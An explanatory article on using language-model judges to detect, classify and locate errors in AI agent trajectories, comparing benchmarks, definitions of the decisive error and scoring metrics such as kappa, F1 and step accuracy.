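# Language-Model Judges for Classifying and Locating Errors in Agent Runs

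## What does a language-model judge do with an agent run?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in a loop. It calls a tool (a web search, a database query, a few lines of code), reads the result and chooses its next action, until it declares the task finished or runs out of turns. An agent run is one attempt at a task. The software around the agent logs the messages, tool calls and tool outputs in order. This log is called the trajectory, and each numbered entry is a step. When a run fails, the trajectory often contains the reason, but nothing marks the error, so someone has to read through the steps to find it. A language-model judge is a second language model that does this reading. Developers prompt it with the trajectory and a list of known error types, and it reports what went wrong and, in some set-ups, at which step.

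A failure category is a named kind of error on the list, such as misreading a tool's output. The codebook is the document that defines the categories, gives examples of them, and explains which one applies when two seem to fit. Papers on agents mostly call it a taxonomy. People can label the same trajectories using the same codebook, and researchers score a judge against these human labels.

Another unit, the span, comes from ordinary software monitoring. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) contains 148 human-labeled trajectories recorded in OpenTelemetry, a standard logging format in which a span is a single logged operation, such as one call to the model. In other datasets, a span is a stretch of several steps with one local aim, so two "per span" accuracy figures may not measure the same thing.

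### A retail agent counts T-shirts

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates an online shop in which an agent serves customers. The shop's database holds 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent has a written policy to follow and fifteen tools, seven of which change the database. Another language model plays the customer. For *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) read 29 failed runs from this shop by hand. The runs had a median length of 36 steps.

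In one of these runs, the agent calls a tool named get_product_details and then reports "11 available" T-shirt options. The tool's output lists every variant of the shirt with a flag for whether it is available. The number of variants whose flag is true is not 11, so a reader can catch the mistake from the trajectory alone.

Barke and colleagues marked two errors in the run. At step 3 the agent gave out product information before authenticating the customer, which violated the shop's policy. The annotators treated this error as recovered because the agent authenticated the customer later, before it handled anything personal. At step 7 the agent miscounted the shirts, and it did not recover from that error. The annotators recorded step 7 as the root cause and "Misinterpretation of Tool Output" as the category.

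### Grading the result and diagnosing the run

Most agent benchmarks grade only how a run ends. In the retail shop the grade is a product of two numbers, each 0 or 1:

r = r_action × r_output

The first factor is 1 if the final database matches the one correct outcome exactly. The second is 1 if the agent's replies contain all the required information, such as a particular refund amount. Yao and colleagues chose this rule because it is quick to compute and does not depend on opinion, and it is adequate for ranking agents.

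A developer learns very little from the score about what to repair. The T-shirt run scores 0 because the agent gave a count that does not match the required output. In another run from the same collection, the customer wanted to drop a garden hose from a pending order. The agent wrongly assumed that the shop allows partial cancellation and cancelled the whole order, so this run also scores 0. The first agent misread data and the second misjudged what the rules permit, so the two errors presumably need different fixes.

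A grade can also be wrong about whether the agent made an error. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent may process a return without the customer's explicit confirmation, which breaks the policy, and still earn a 1. They also read 40 failed retail runs and traced 4 of them to typos or ambiguities in the simulated customer's instructions, which are faults in the benchmark. Microsoft Research's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* (2026), the post that announced AgentRx, argues that to build safe agents, developers need to know when a run became unrecoverable and have evidence of what went wrong at that point, which they can't get from asking "Did the task finish?"

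### Detecting, classifying and locating

A judge can have three tasks. Detection means deciding whether the run, or a given part of it, contains an error. Classification means assigning a failure category. Localisation means naming the step or span where the error occurs. For the T-shirt run, a judge that did all three would report that there is an error, that it is a misinterpretation of tool output and that it occurs at step 7.

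A judge can identify the right step but choose the wrong category. For example, it might point to step 7 and call the error "Invention of New Information", which the AgentRx codebook defines as introducing or altering information without grounding in the input, the context or a tool's output. That label is wrong by the human standard but understandable, since the number 11 isn't grounded in the tool's output. A judge might also choose the right category but attach it to a later step where the agent repeats the number.

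A judge's tasks depend on what its designers give it. If they pass along only runs that have already failed, as Barke and colleagues do, most of the detection is done before the judge starts. Deshpande and colleagues set a harder task, in which the judge has to find every error in a trajectory. Their annotators recorded 841 errors, an average of 5.68 per trajectory. These fall in 575 of the 1,987 spans, so about seven in ten spans contain no error. Each error record in their dataset gives a category, the identifier of the span, a quotation from the log as evidence, a short description and a rating of the impact. In one record, the agent was told to print at most 500 characters but printed a tool's entire output. The annotators classified this as "Context Handling Failures" and rated its impact as medium.

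### What the judge receives and returns

The simplest judge that Barke and colleagues tested works from a single prompt and the full trajectory with its steps numbered. The prompt defines nine failure categories in a few lines each and adds a tenth, "Inconclusive", for sparing use. It then lays down a procedure. The judge scans from the start to the first failure and looks ahead for evidence that the agent put it right. If the agent did, the judge moves on to the next failure; if not, that step is the answer. (This is one definition of the error worth finding, and other projects use different ones.)

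The reply has four fields. Filled in from the human labels, a correct reply for the T-shirt run would look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Reason for failure | The agent miscounted the available T-shirts in the tool's output |
| Category number | 4, Misinterpretation of Tool Output |
| Reason for the step | The agent made up for the missing authentication at step 3; it did not recover from the wrong count at step 7 |
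| Step | 7 |

To reach that conclusion, the judge has to notice a missing authentication, find the later step that made up for it, and then count the variants correctly, the same task the agent got wrong. The full AgentRx system uses a short program to count them instead.

### How the practice arose

People first did this work by hand. For the 2024 paper, Yao and colleagues read through their failed runs, set aside the 4 faulty tasks and sorted the remaining 36. About 55% of these failures were caused by wrong tool arguments or wrong information given to the customer, 25% by wrong decisions under the shop's rules and 19% by the agent only partly carrying out requests. Meanwhile, researchers had begun to use language models to grade the answers of chat systems, because older automatic scores such as BLEU and ROUGE, which measure word overlap with a reference text, measured quality poorly.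 Deshpande and colleagues wrote in 2025 that such judges were not yet widely used on trajectories, which require sound reasoning over very long inputs. Testing judges on trajectories required human labels, and several labeled sets appeared in spring 2025: MAST, by Cemri and colleagues, on failures of reasoning and coordination; Who&When, by Zhang and colleagues, on which agent in a team made the mistake and when; and TRAIL, by Deshpande and colleagues. By 2026, benchmark builders routinely used judges in their error analysis.

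### One pipeline from end to end

*CocoaBench* (CocoaBench team, April 2026) includes its judge's full prompt and settings, so a reader can follow the whole process. The benchmark has 153 tasks for general-purpose agents, and 98% of the tasks require more than one of three abilities: reading images, searching the web and writing code. Each task has a script that checks the final answer, so no language model decides which runs pass. The judge then explains the failures.

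The team ran six models on all the tasks in a shared framework, for a total of 918 runs, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 (one of the six) classify the failed ones. They report 712 failures in the body of the paper and 722 in the appendix, where their counts for the individual models add up to 718. The discrepancy is too small to change the overall findings.

Their codebook has nine categories in three groups: reasoning and planning (E1), tools and execution (E2) and visual grounding (E3).

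| Code | Category | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| E1.1 | Incorrect reasoning | The agent solves an easier problem than the one set, or follows a flawed strategy |
| E1.2 | Imprecision | The procedure is right but the value is off, through early rounding or the wrong range of data |
| E1.3 | Format error | The agent has the answer but leaves out the required tags or hands in only part of it |
| E2.1 | Infinite loop | The agent repeats a failing action or keeps adjusting details of a hopeless approach |
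| E2.2 | Anti-bot barriers | The agent takes a website's bot check for the page it wanted |
| E2.3 | Tool result hallucination | The agent invents a tool or its output, or carries on after early findings have dropped out of its context |
| E3.1 | Visual detail | The agent misreads small text, icons or lines |
| E3.2 | Visual knowledge | The agent perceives the image correctly but cannot identify what it shows |
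| E3.3 | Missing visual perception | The agent reads a page's underlying code and misses what appears only on the screen |

For each failed run the judge receives five inputs:

1. the name of the task;
2. the full task instruction;
3. the expected answer, copied from the checking script;
4. a summary of the run, with its status, the number of iterations, the agent's answer and the script's feedback;
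5. the trajectory, as a text of thoughts, actions and observations.

The third input is a considerable help. A developer who is debugging an agent in live use rarely has the correct answer to hand.

A program shortens the trajectory before it goes to the judge. It removes all screenshots and image data and truncates every other observation, keeping the first 500 characters of a web page's text, 400 of a list of page elements, 300 of a page's HTML and 600 of the output from most other tools. This preserves page titles and status codes. If the trajectory is still longer than a million characters, the program cuts out the middle, which happened in fewer than 2% of runs.

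The cuts greatly reduce how much the judge has to read, but they also limit what it can verify. They would almost certainly truncate the retail agent's T-shirt output, because a list of a dozen or so variants, each with an identifier, its options and an availability flag, runs well past 600 characters. A judge with only the first few variants could not recount them. The visual categories pose a similar problem. In one of the codebook's examples, the agent reads an elevation in a video frame as 8710 metres when the label shows 8690. A judge without the frame can compare the answer with the expected one and study the agent's written thoughts, but it has to infer that the agent misread the frame.

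The judge is better placed when the evidence is text. One task asks how often a PhD thesis cites certain references in its main body, excluding appendices. The agent searched the entire document and answered 5, but the expected answer was 4. The instruction, both numbers and the search command all remain after the run is shortened, and a competent reader could find the cause from these alone. The CocoaBench team use this run to illustrate E1.2, so the judge's correct reply would be only "E1.2".

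That is because the team allow only comma-separated codes in the reply, which a one-line program can parse, and do not ask for reasoning. They tell the judge to list every category that "partially or primarily" matches the failure and to include a category when in doubt. If no category fits, the judge may write OTHER and a short phrase, which it did in fewer than 0.5% of runs. The nine categories may cover nearly everything, but the prompt would keep this figure low regardless, because it encourages partial matches and restricts OTHER to cases where "truly nothing fits".

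Bare codes are easy to produce and count, but they come with no step number, quotation or reason, so anyone who doubts a label has to reread the trajectory from the start. With the four-field reply of Barke and colleagues, a reader can at least check a specific step, for example by counting the shirts at step 7.

The codebook's examples do not always agree. CocoaBench illustrates both E1.3 and E3.3 with the same agent on the same task, which asks for the month with the highest profit margin on a dashboard and the year with the most volatile margins. The agent answers May, at 26.0%, in both examples. The explanation for E1.3 treats May as correct and identifies the error as omitting the year, but the one for E3.3 gives March, at 15.3%, as the correct month. Unless the task changed between the two runs, one of the explanations is wrong, and a judge that learned the categories from these examples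 would have conflicting guidance.

A program then adds up the codes. Across all six models, reasoning and planning account for 54% of the codes, visual grounding for 29%, and tools and execution for 17%. A run with three codes counts three times, so these figures do not mean that 54% of the failed runs involved bad reasoning. The team also use these counts to compare models, and conclude, for example, that Kimi K2.5 gets stuck in loops and loses track of the required format more often than GPT-5.4. They report no comparison of the judge's codes with human labels, so it is unclear how much of such a difference comes from the agents and how much from the judge.

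## Which error should the judge find?

A failed run often contains several mistakes, and dataset builders have given their annotators different instructions about which to mark. Four definitions of the target error cover most of the published work. The correct answer for a run can change with the definition, so a judge can do well on one and badly on another even if it reads the runs equally well.

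### Four targets

In TRAIL, Deshpande and colleagues ask the judge to find every error in the trajectory. The judge needs a standard for what counts as an error, but it does not have to explain the run's outcome.

*Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents TELBench, a benchmark of runs in which agents research hard questions on the web. The judge should mark a span, which can cover several steps, as an error only if it "introduces, relies on, amplifies, or finalizes" a mistaken or unsupported judgment that affects the answer. Failed searches, tentative guesses and mistakes that the agent recovered from do not count by themselves. The judge therefore has to distinguish, for example, a name that the agent only searches for from one that it treats as settled, and then find the later spans that build on the settled name.

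The Who&When dataset, from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, has one correct step per run, the decisive error. It covers 184 failed runs by teams of agents. Write τ for the recorded run, with Z(τ) = 1 if it failed and 0 if it succeeded. Now replace the action at step t with a correct one, leave everything before t as it was, and call the resulting run τ_t. Then:

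Δ_t = 1 if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ_t) = 0; otherwise Δ_t = 0

t* = the smallest t for which Δ_t = 1

The indicator Δ_t is 1 when the run failed but would have succeeded if step t had been corrected. The label is the earliest such step, t*, and the agent that took it.

The definition is vague about what happens after the correction. Zhang and colleagues write that the later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this corrects the agent's later mistakes too, which would make the first mistake in almost any run decisive. Two other papers use the term "decisive error" differently. *ReCast* (2026) has the system re-execute from the corrected step, so the agent can make more mistakes. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) leaves out the correction and defines the decisive error as the earliest step that introduces the error responsible for the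 failure.

Barke and colleagues label the first unrecoverable failure. Their annotators marked every failure in a run, then worked backward from the end to the earliest one from which the agent did not recover. "Unrecoverable" is a little strong, since the retail agent could have recounted the T-shirts in any later message but didn't. The advantage is that the trajectory shows whether the agent recovered, so the judge has less need to imagine a run that never happened. The full AgentRx judge still has to do some of this, because it looks for the first violation that explains the failure, which Barke and colleagues describe as a step whose correction would plausibly change the outcome.

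### One run, four answers

Suppose an agent has to find how many more people a town had in the 2021 census than in the 2011 census. The statistics office publishes a spreadsheet with one row per town.

1. The agent plans to find both figures and subtract.
2. It searches for the town under a misspelt name and finds nothing.
3. It corrects the spelling and finds the statistics office's page, which links to the spreadsheet.
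4. It gives its file tool the address of the page instead of the spreadsheet, gets an error message and gives up on the file.
5. It finds an encyclopedia article with correct figures for both the town and the surrounding district.
6. It takes the town's figure for 2011 (41,200) but the district's for 2021 (58,600).
7. It subtracts and gets 17,400.
8. It reports 17,400. The correct answer is 2,700.

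If each step is its own span, the four targets give these answers:

| Target | Steps | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Every error | 2, 4, 6 | The agent misspells a name, misuses a tool and misreads a table; the subtraction itself is sound |
| Harmful spans | 6, 7, 8 | The agent introduces a wrong figure, calculates with it and reports the result |
| Decisive error | 4 | With the spreadsheet open, the agent would have read both figures from one row |
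| First unrecoverable failure | 6 | The agent found another good source after step 4 but never corrected the figure from step 6 |

If the agent continues on its own after step 2 is corrected, it only reaches the same page one step sooner, so step 2 is not decisive. Zhang and colleagues' wording suggests that all later actions are corrected too, which would make step 2 the decisive error.

The case for step 4 as the decisive error depends on the contents of a file that the agent never opened. If the spreadsheet had mixed towns with districts, the agent might have confused them there as well, and the decisive error would then be at step 6. A judge that sees only the trajectory can't tell which step is decisive.

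Some runs have no decisive error. If an agent makes two independent mistakes and either alone would make the answer wrong, the run still fails if only one is corrected, so Δ_t is 0 at every step. This may be fairly common. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a language model read 95 failed runs, 88 of them from Who&When. In 34 of the 95, it found a second, causally independent fault whose effects also reached the failure.

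The same researchers also searched the text of all the Who&When trajectories, which did not require a model to interpret them. They found that 26 of the 58 runs by Magentic-One, a hand-built team of agents, ended when the model provider's content filter blocked a request from the coordinating agent. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The human annotators still blamed an agent in each case, and in 21 cases they blamed one other than the coordinator. Correcting the blamed agent's mistake might have let the team finish the task before the crash, or it might have changed nothing.

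### Two labels for the same run

The decisive error and the first unrecoverable failure also conflict in real data, because 44 of the AgentRx runs come from Who&When. These runs all use Magentic-One, in which an Orchestrator directs specialists such as a WebSurfer and a FileSurfer.

In one run, a team of agents had to extract time spans from documents on the web and compare them. Who&When marks step 3, on the grounds that the WebSurfer could not reliably access the documents. Barke and colleagues record failures at steps 13 and 17, where the WebSurfer did not download and search a PDF as instructed. The Orchestrator then noticed that information was missing and gave the job to the FileSurfer. At step 33 the FileSurfer tried to read a file at a path that did not exist, having saved the paper somewhere else. The team never recovered from that failure, so the AgentRx label is step 33.

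The early access failure may still have been the cause, although Barke and colleagues rule it out because the team recovered from it. If the WebSurfer had obtained the documents at step 3, the Orchestrator might never have called the FileSurfer, and there would have been no path to get wrong. Step 3 would then be the decisive error and step 33 the first unrecoverable failure, like steps 4 and 6 in the census example. Settling this would require rerunning the task with step 3 corrected.

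The two datasets name the same step in only 16 of the 44 shared runs. A judge that reproduced one dataset's labels perfectly would therefore score 36% against the other's on these runs. Published accuracies on the two datasets do not measure the same skill, so a higher figure on one is weak evidence that a judge is better. When Barke and colleagues compared their judge with the one from Who&When, they used only the 16 runs with matching labels and changed the older judge's prompt to request the first unrecoverable step. This makes the comparison fairer, but those runs are probably the clearer ones, and with only 16, each run changes the accuracy by more than six percentage points. Some of the 28 conflicts presumably arise because annotators read a run differently, not because the datasets define the error differently.

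A comparison by Wang, Wen and colleagues also suggests that definitions of the target error diverge. Their annotating model looked for the earliest error that led to the failure. In 88 Who&When runs, it chose the human-labelled step 40 times, an earlier step 37 times and a later one 11 times. The earlier steps usually contained a plan or list of facts with the wrong assumption that the labelled step then acted on. In most of the 11 later cases, the agents had repaired the labelled error and then failed because of another, a pattern Barke and colleagues also describe. The team checked those 11 cases by hand but have no human check of the rest, so the counts are better evidence that definitions diverge than that either label is right.

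### Errors in runs that succeed

Before selecting runs for TELBench, Wang, Feng and colleagues annotated 2,790 successful and failed runs. They found error spans in 36.9% of the successful ones. The definition requires an error to affect the path to the answer, but the answer can still be correct because an unsupported claim can happen to be true. For example, an agent may settle on the right person without checking the one fact that would confirm it. Gaps in evidence were the most frequent kind of fault, yet runs that contained them failed less often than runs with any of several rarer kinds, such as a missed check or a fixation on an early candidate.

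A successful run has no decisive error and no first unrecoverable failure, but a judge that must always output a step will output one anyway. Developers who want to audit successful runs therefore need one of the other two targets or a judge that can output "none". If more than a third of successful runs contain an error that looks harmful, finding such an error in a failed run does not establish that it caused the failure.

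### Running the correction

The Who&When annotators chose their labels by reading and discussion, and they imagined the corrected runs rather than executing them. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that a claim about causes requires restoring an intermediate state of the run, changing one thing, and letting the same agent continue. This is still rare. They had two language models classify 41 papers on agent failures, and one model counted one paper that restores an intermediate state in this way, while the other counted three.

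Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, built a benchmark around such a test. Their agents work in a simulated retailer's back office where every tool is deterministic. A judge reads a failed run and names one step and one replacement action. The software restores the state before that step, carries out the replacement and lets the agent finish, five times over. It also repeats the agent's original action five times from the same point as a placebo. The score is the difference:

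causal repair = success rate with the replacement − success rate with the original action

When the software restarted the runs from random steps without correcting anything, the agents succeeded 27.7% of the time. Without this placebo control, someone testing corrections by replay would often attribute a lucky success to the correction.

One of their 62 test runs shows that a yes-or-no indicator fits the results poorly. Over 44 steps, an agent compensated a customer for late deliveries, and the only fault in the final state was a missing or incomplete email. Most of the judges rewrote the email at step 43. With the best rewrites, the agent succeeded five times out of five, compared with once with the original email. Two judges had the agent look up an order at step 34, which raised its successes from none to three. A third directed it to a different order at the same step, which gained only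 one success. If three successes out of five are enough, the decisive error is at step 34, because that step comes first. Otherwise, it is at step 43. Zhang and colleagues' formula has no threshold, and five repetitions are too few to set one with confidence.

Other replays suggest that many failures have no single decisive step. According to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), only 11.1% of τ-bench failures have a decisive step that replay can verify. The share ranges from 0% to 87.4% across benchmarks. On benchmarks where it is low, the labelled step is almost always where the agent gives up. These figures are a serious problem for any dataset that assigns a decisive error to every failed run, although failing to find a repair does not prove that none exists.

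Researchers can also insert errors into successful runs. For Who&When Pro, they replay the first part of a successful run and insert one error, so they know where the error is. Pakhomov and Nijkamp report 12,326 labels made this way. However, inserting an error can leave traces. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports cues in Who&When Pro that help predict the label, and in ALFAgent, another set of runs with inserted errors, picking the last step that contains any reasoning finds the error 99.7% of the time.

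A replay must be faithful to count as evidence, and this requires more than saving the visible state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored identical snapshots of 24 states in an environment whose tools fail at random. The restored runs departed from the live run in 9 states when the failure rate was 5% and in 20 states when it was 20%, because the snapshots did not include the position in the stream of random numbers. Saving that position removed every difference. Canale and Soulis avoid the problem by using a deterministic environment, and they check that replay reproduces each earlier observation byte for byte. Runs that used live websites, including much of Who&When, can't be replayed this way.

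### Several defensible answers

Replay can show that more than one correction works. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues at KAIST and Adobe, 2026) goes further and argues that often no single step is the correct one to blame for a failed run, because people disagree about how the agents should have proceeded. For example, one analyst expects a team to search the web first and blames the step where it wrote code, while another finds the code acceptable and blames a later step.

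For MP-Bench, a dataset by In and colleagues, three experts independently examined every step of 289 runs and marked the steps they thought had induced the failure. Of the steps that anyone marked, 56.1% were marked by one expert, 27.8% by two and 16.2% by all three. To preserve this disagreement, the researchers rank the steps by the share of experts who marked them. They also run the judge several times and rank the steps it identifies by how often each appears in its answers.

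They compare the two lists using normalised discounted cumulative gain, a measure from web search. In its simpler form, each step's score is the share of experts who marked it, divided by log₂(position on the judge's list + 1). The sum of these scores is divided by the sum for the ideal order. Suppose all three experts mark step 1, two mark step 3, one marks step 2 and one marks step 4. A judge that ranks the steps 2, 1, 3, 4 scores 0.83. If the dataset had kept only step 1 as its label and the judge had answered step 2, the judge would score 0 on exact-step accuracy.

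In and colleagues conclude that earlier benchmarks made judges look weak by accepting only one label. The experts did disagree, but their disagreement only partly supports this conclusion. They could mark as many steps as they liked and had no shared view of the correct strategy, so a step marked by only one expert may reflect a different standard or an error that the other two overlooked. The new measure is also more lenient, because a judge can add wrong steps at the bottom of its list without lowering its score. A good ranking score therefore does not show that the judge could name the step a developer should repair.

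Asking for a single answer is practical, since a developer has to start somewhere and checking one candidate step takes less reading than checking eight. Clear rules for ties can make the choice less arbitrary. Under the prompt in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), for instance, the judge should prefer the first step at which the agent had enough information to act correctly and still went wrong. If a flawed strategy recurs, the judge must pick the step that introduced it. With such rules, two careful readers can arrive at the same step, though it may not be the only cause.

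In the benchmark by Canale and Soulis, the judge commits to one step, and any step earns credit if the correction there helps the agent succeed. Judges that chose the step most popular among the other models gained 48.1 points of causal repair on average. Those that chose another step still gained 30.5, though they would have received no credit if scoring had required an exact match with the popular step.

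## How is a judge scored against human labels?

Several metrics measure how often a judge agrees with human labels, and a judge can score well on one and badly on another.

### Flags, misses and false alarms

A judge may give a yes-or-no answer for each failure category, indicating whether the category occurs in a run. A true positive (TP) is a yes from both the judge and the annotators, and a true negative (TN) is a no from both. A false positive (FP) is a yes from the judge and a no from the annotators, and a false negative (FN) is the reverse.

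The MAST judge makes a good worked example. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, had OpenAI's o1 model, with worked examples in its prompt, check runs by teams of agents for 14 failure categories. Against held-out human labels it reached an accuracy of 0.94, a recall of 0.77 and a precision of 0.833. The results table does not list the four counts, but these figures are enough to work out their proportions. Call the three figures A, R and P, and let p be the share of questions to which the annotators answered yes. The judge misses p(1 − R) of all cases and wrongly flags pR(1 − P)/P. Together these make up the 1 − A answers that are wrong, so:

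p = (1 − A) / [(1 − R) + R(1 − P)/P] = 0.06 / 0.384 ≈ 0.156

Out of every 1,000 answers, that gives:

| | Annotators: yes | Annotators: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: yes | 120 (TP) | 24 (FP) | 144 |
| Judge: no | 36 (FN) | 820 (TN) | 856 |
| Total | 156 | 844 | 1,000 |

This reconstruction uses pooled figures and assumes that all three come from one table of yes-or-no answers. Rounding in the accuracy alone means the prevalence could be from 14% to 17%. The usual measures can be calculated from the table. The last column gives the scores of a useless judge that always answers no.

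| Measure | Formula | MAST judge | Always no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all answers | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.77 | 0 |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.83 | undefined |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.80 | 0 |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 0.97 | 1 |
| Cohen's kappa | (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) | 0.77 | 0 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. It ignores true negatives, which is useful when they make up nearly all the answers.

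### Agreement beyond chance

The useless judge scores 84% on accuracy because most categories are absent from most runs. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. In the formula, p_o is the observed agreement, which is the same as accuracy, and p_e is the agreement to expect if the judge and the annotators kept their overall rates of yes and no but answered independently. For the MAST judge:

p_e = 0.156 × 0.144 + 0.844 × 0.856 ≈ 0.745

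κ = (0.94 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.77

Cemri and colleagues also report a kappa of 0.77, which supports the reconstruction. Their result for o1 without the worked examples supports it too. Its accuracy of 0.89, recall of 0.62 and precision of 0.68 imply a prevalence of 16% and a kappa of 0.58, which matches the published kappa. The two versions of the judge differ by only five percentage points in accuracy but by 0.19 in kappa.

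If the judge instead picks one category per run from a list, p_e is the annotators' share times the judge's share for each category, summed over all categories.

A judge can also look accurate by labeling every run a failure, if most of the runs did fail. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* describes a test set of 660 customer-service runs, of which 596 failed. A Mistral model labeled 99% of the runs as failures. Its accuracy must have been close to 90%, but it must have identified only a few of the 64 successful runs. The researchers therefore also ranked the runs by the probability the model gave to its verdict and computed the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run ranks above a randomly chosen successful one. The judge's AUROC was 0.43, below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

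### Rare categories

The MAST figures pool 14 categories that differ greatly in frequency. Across the full dataset of 1,642 trajectories, most of which only the judge labelled, Cemri and colleagues report a rate of 15.7% for agents repeating steps and 1.5% for an agent disobeying its assigned role. The held-out labels came from agreement studies that covered 21 trajectories in total. At a rate of 1.5%, those would contain an expected 0.3 role violations, so a judge that can't recognise role violations would probably have scored just as well as one that can.

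A judge with the same recall and specificity on every category will have lower precision and kappa on the rare ones. Suppose it keeps the recall of 0.77 and specificity of 0.97 from the reconstruction, but the category occurs in only 15 of 1,000 runs. It finds about 12 of the 15 and wrongly flags about 28 of the other 985. Accuracy rises to 97% because nearly all the runs are negatives, which the judge usually labels correctly. Precision falls to 29%, meaning about seven in ten flagged runs are false alarms, and kappa falls to 0.41.

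TRAIL uses a weighted F1, which has a similar problem. It is the average of the F1 scores for the individual categories, with each weighted by its number of labelled errors:

weighted F1 = Σ (n_c / N) × F1_c

Here n_c is the number of labelled errors in category c and N is the total. Formatting errors and failures to follow instructions make up 353 of the 841 errors in the dataset, so they carry 42% of the weight. Deshpande and colleagues also report a score for each category. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.39 overall on the web-research runs, but 0.70 on goal deviation and 0.00 on context handling failures. A plain average would give rare categories equal weight, but the score for a category with three examples can move from 0 to 1 on the basis of those few cases. It is better to publish each category's score along with its number of labelled errors.

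### Scoring the step

When the judge names one step per run, the usual measures compare its answer ŝ with the labelled step s over N runs:

exact-step accuracy = (number of runs with ŝ = s) / N

accuracy within r steps = (number of runs with |ŝ − s| ≤ r) / N

average step distance = (sum of |ŝ − s| over all runs) / N

Barke and colleagues report all three measures, with r set to 1, 3 and 5. In the census example, if the judge answers step 4 and the label is step 6, the answer is wrong under exact-step accuracy and within one step, but correct within three steps. Its distance is 2.

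A near miss can still be useful, since a developer who opens the trajectory two steps early will probably see the error. But a five-step tolerance is much more lenient on a short run. One of the three AgentRx collections, from an incident-response system called Flash, has runs of two to six steps. No two steps in such a run are more than five apart, so any judge that names an existing step scores 100% at this tolerance. In a 36-step retail run, the window around a label covers at most 11 steps. Average distance has a different weakness, because one guess that is far off can dominate it. A judge that is exactly right on nine runs and 50 steps off on the tenth has an average distance of five steps, the same as a judge that is always off by five.

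Kappa has no standard counterpart for steps, but *Structural Baselines Matter* proposes a correction with the same purpose. It compares the judge with three rules that never read the run and always name the first, middle or last step:

positional lift = judge's exact-step accuracy − accuracy of the best rule

Choosing the best rule on the same runs that test it would overstate the rule's accuracy, so the researchers choose it on a random half of the runs, score it on the other half and average over many splits. In their data, the last-step rule is correct 67% to 96% of the time, so a judge with 70% exact-step accuracy could be anywhere from 3 points better than the rule to 26 points worse. A lift of zero doesn't prove that the judge was guessing. It might read every run carefully and correctly conclude that the last step was at fault, but a developer could have got the same answers from the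 rule without running a judge.

When a run contains several errors, category accuracy also depends on which error the judge's category has to match. Barke and colleagues score it in four ways, requiring a match with the first unrecoverable failure, any recorded failure, the earliest failure or the last one. In the T-shirt run, a judge that gave the category of the missing authentication at step 3 would be wrong under the first rule and right under the second and third. The "any" figure can never be lower than the others, so it should not be used as the accuracy of the diagnosis.

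### The joint score in TRAIL

TRAIL's joint score counts the errors for which a judge gets both the category and the span right. Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, a paper from the company Deepchecks, define it as follows:

joint accuracy = (reported errors that match a label on both span and category) / (all reported errors)

Location accuracy is calculated the same way, except that only the span has to match. Both measures divide by the number of errors the judge reported, so they are forms of precision, and missed errors do not lower them. However, the configuration of Hugging Face's *TRAIL Performance Leaderboard* lists the third measure as "Joint F1", which would count missed errors.

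This choice can reverse the ranking of two judges. Suppose annotators marked six errors in a run, about the average for TRAIL. One judge reports one error, which is correct. Another reports six, of which three are correct. By the definition above, the first judge scores 1.0 and the second 0.5. By F1, the first scores 0.29 and the second 0.5. Madvil and colleagues' own system scores 0.62 on joint accuracy and 0.55 on category F1 for the web-research runs. A joint match is harder to achieve than a category match, so the higher joint score would be puzzling if both measures penalised missed errors. Joint scores from two papers are comparable only if both used the same denominator.

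### What 29 runs can show

The test runs are a sample, and another sample would have produced a different score. For an accuracy a measured on n independent runs, the approximate 95% interval is:

a ± 1.96 × √(a(1 − a) / n)

For the 29 retail runs in AgentRx and an accuracy of 54%, the interval is 54% ± 18 points, or 36% to 72%. Halving its width takes four times as many runs. The formula is unreliable for small samples with scores near 0 or 100%. If a judge is right on 10 out of 10 runs, the formula gives an interval of zero width. The Wilson interval, which works better in such cases, runs from 72% to 100%.

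Barke and colleagues run each configuration three times and report the mean and standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how much the judge's answers vary when it reads the same runs again. A judge that gave identical answers each time would have a standard deviation of zero, but its accuracy on new runs would still be uncertain by 18 points. Reading 29 runs three times does not produce 87 independent runs, so entering 87 in the formula would wrongly shrink the interval to about 10 points either way. Errors within one trajectory are not independent either, so a safer method for a dataset like TRAIL is to redraw whole trajectories at random, with replacement, and recompute the score many times (a bootstrap).

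Comparing judges is easier in one respect, because both read the same runs and only the runs where they differ matter. But 29 runs is still a small sample. On the retail runs, Barke and colleagues' simplest judge scored 32.2% on exact steps and the judge adapted from Who&When scored 17.2%, a gap of 15 points, or between four and five runs. Suppose the gap were five runs, and the simplest judge were right on every run where only one of them was. If the judges were equally good, each of those five runs would be equally likely to favor either one, and all five would favor the same judge one time in sixteen. The simplest judge may well be better, but this test alone can't establish it.

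The same caution applies to small validation sets for classifiers. *XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (2026) checked a GPT-4 classifier on 32 failures, found 26 correct and reported a kappa of 0.76. The paper gives the accuracy as 82.1%, but 26 out of 32 is 81.3%, with a Wilson interval of 65% to 91%. The classifier was right on 19 of the 21 cases where it reported high confidence and on 7 of the other 11. Sending the uncertain cases to a person seems sensible, but the evidence for it here is only two mistakes in the high-confidence group and four in the other.

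### A validation procedure

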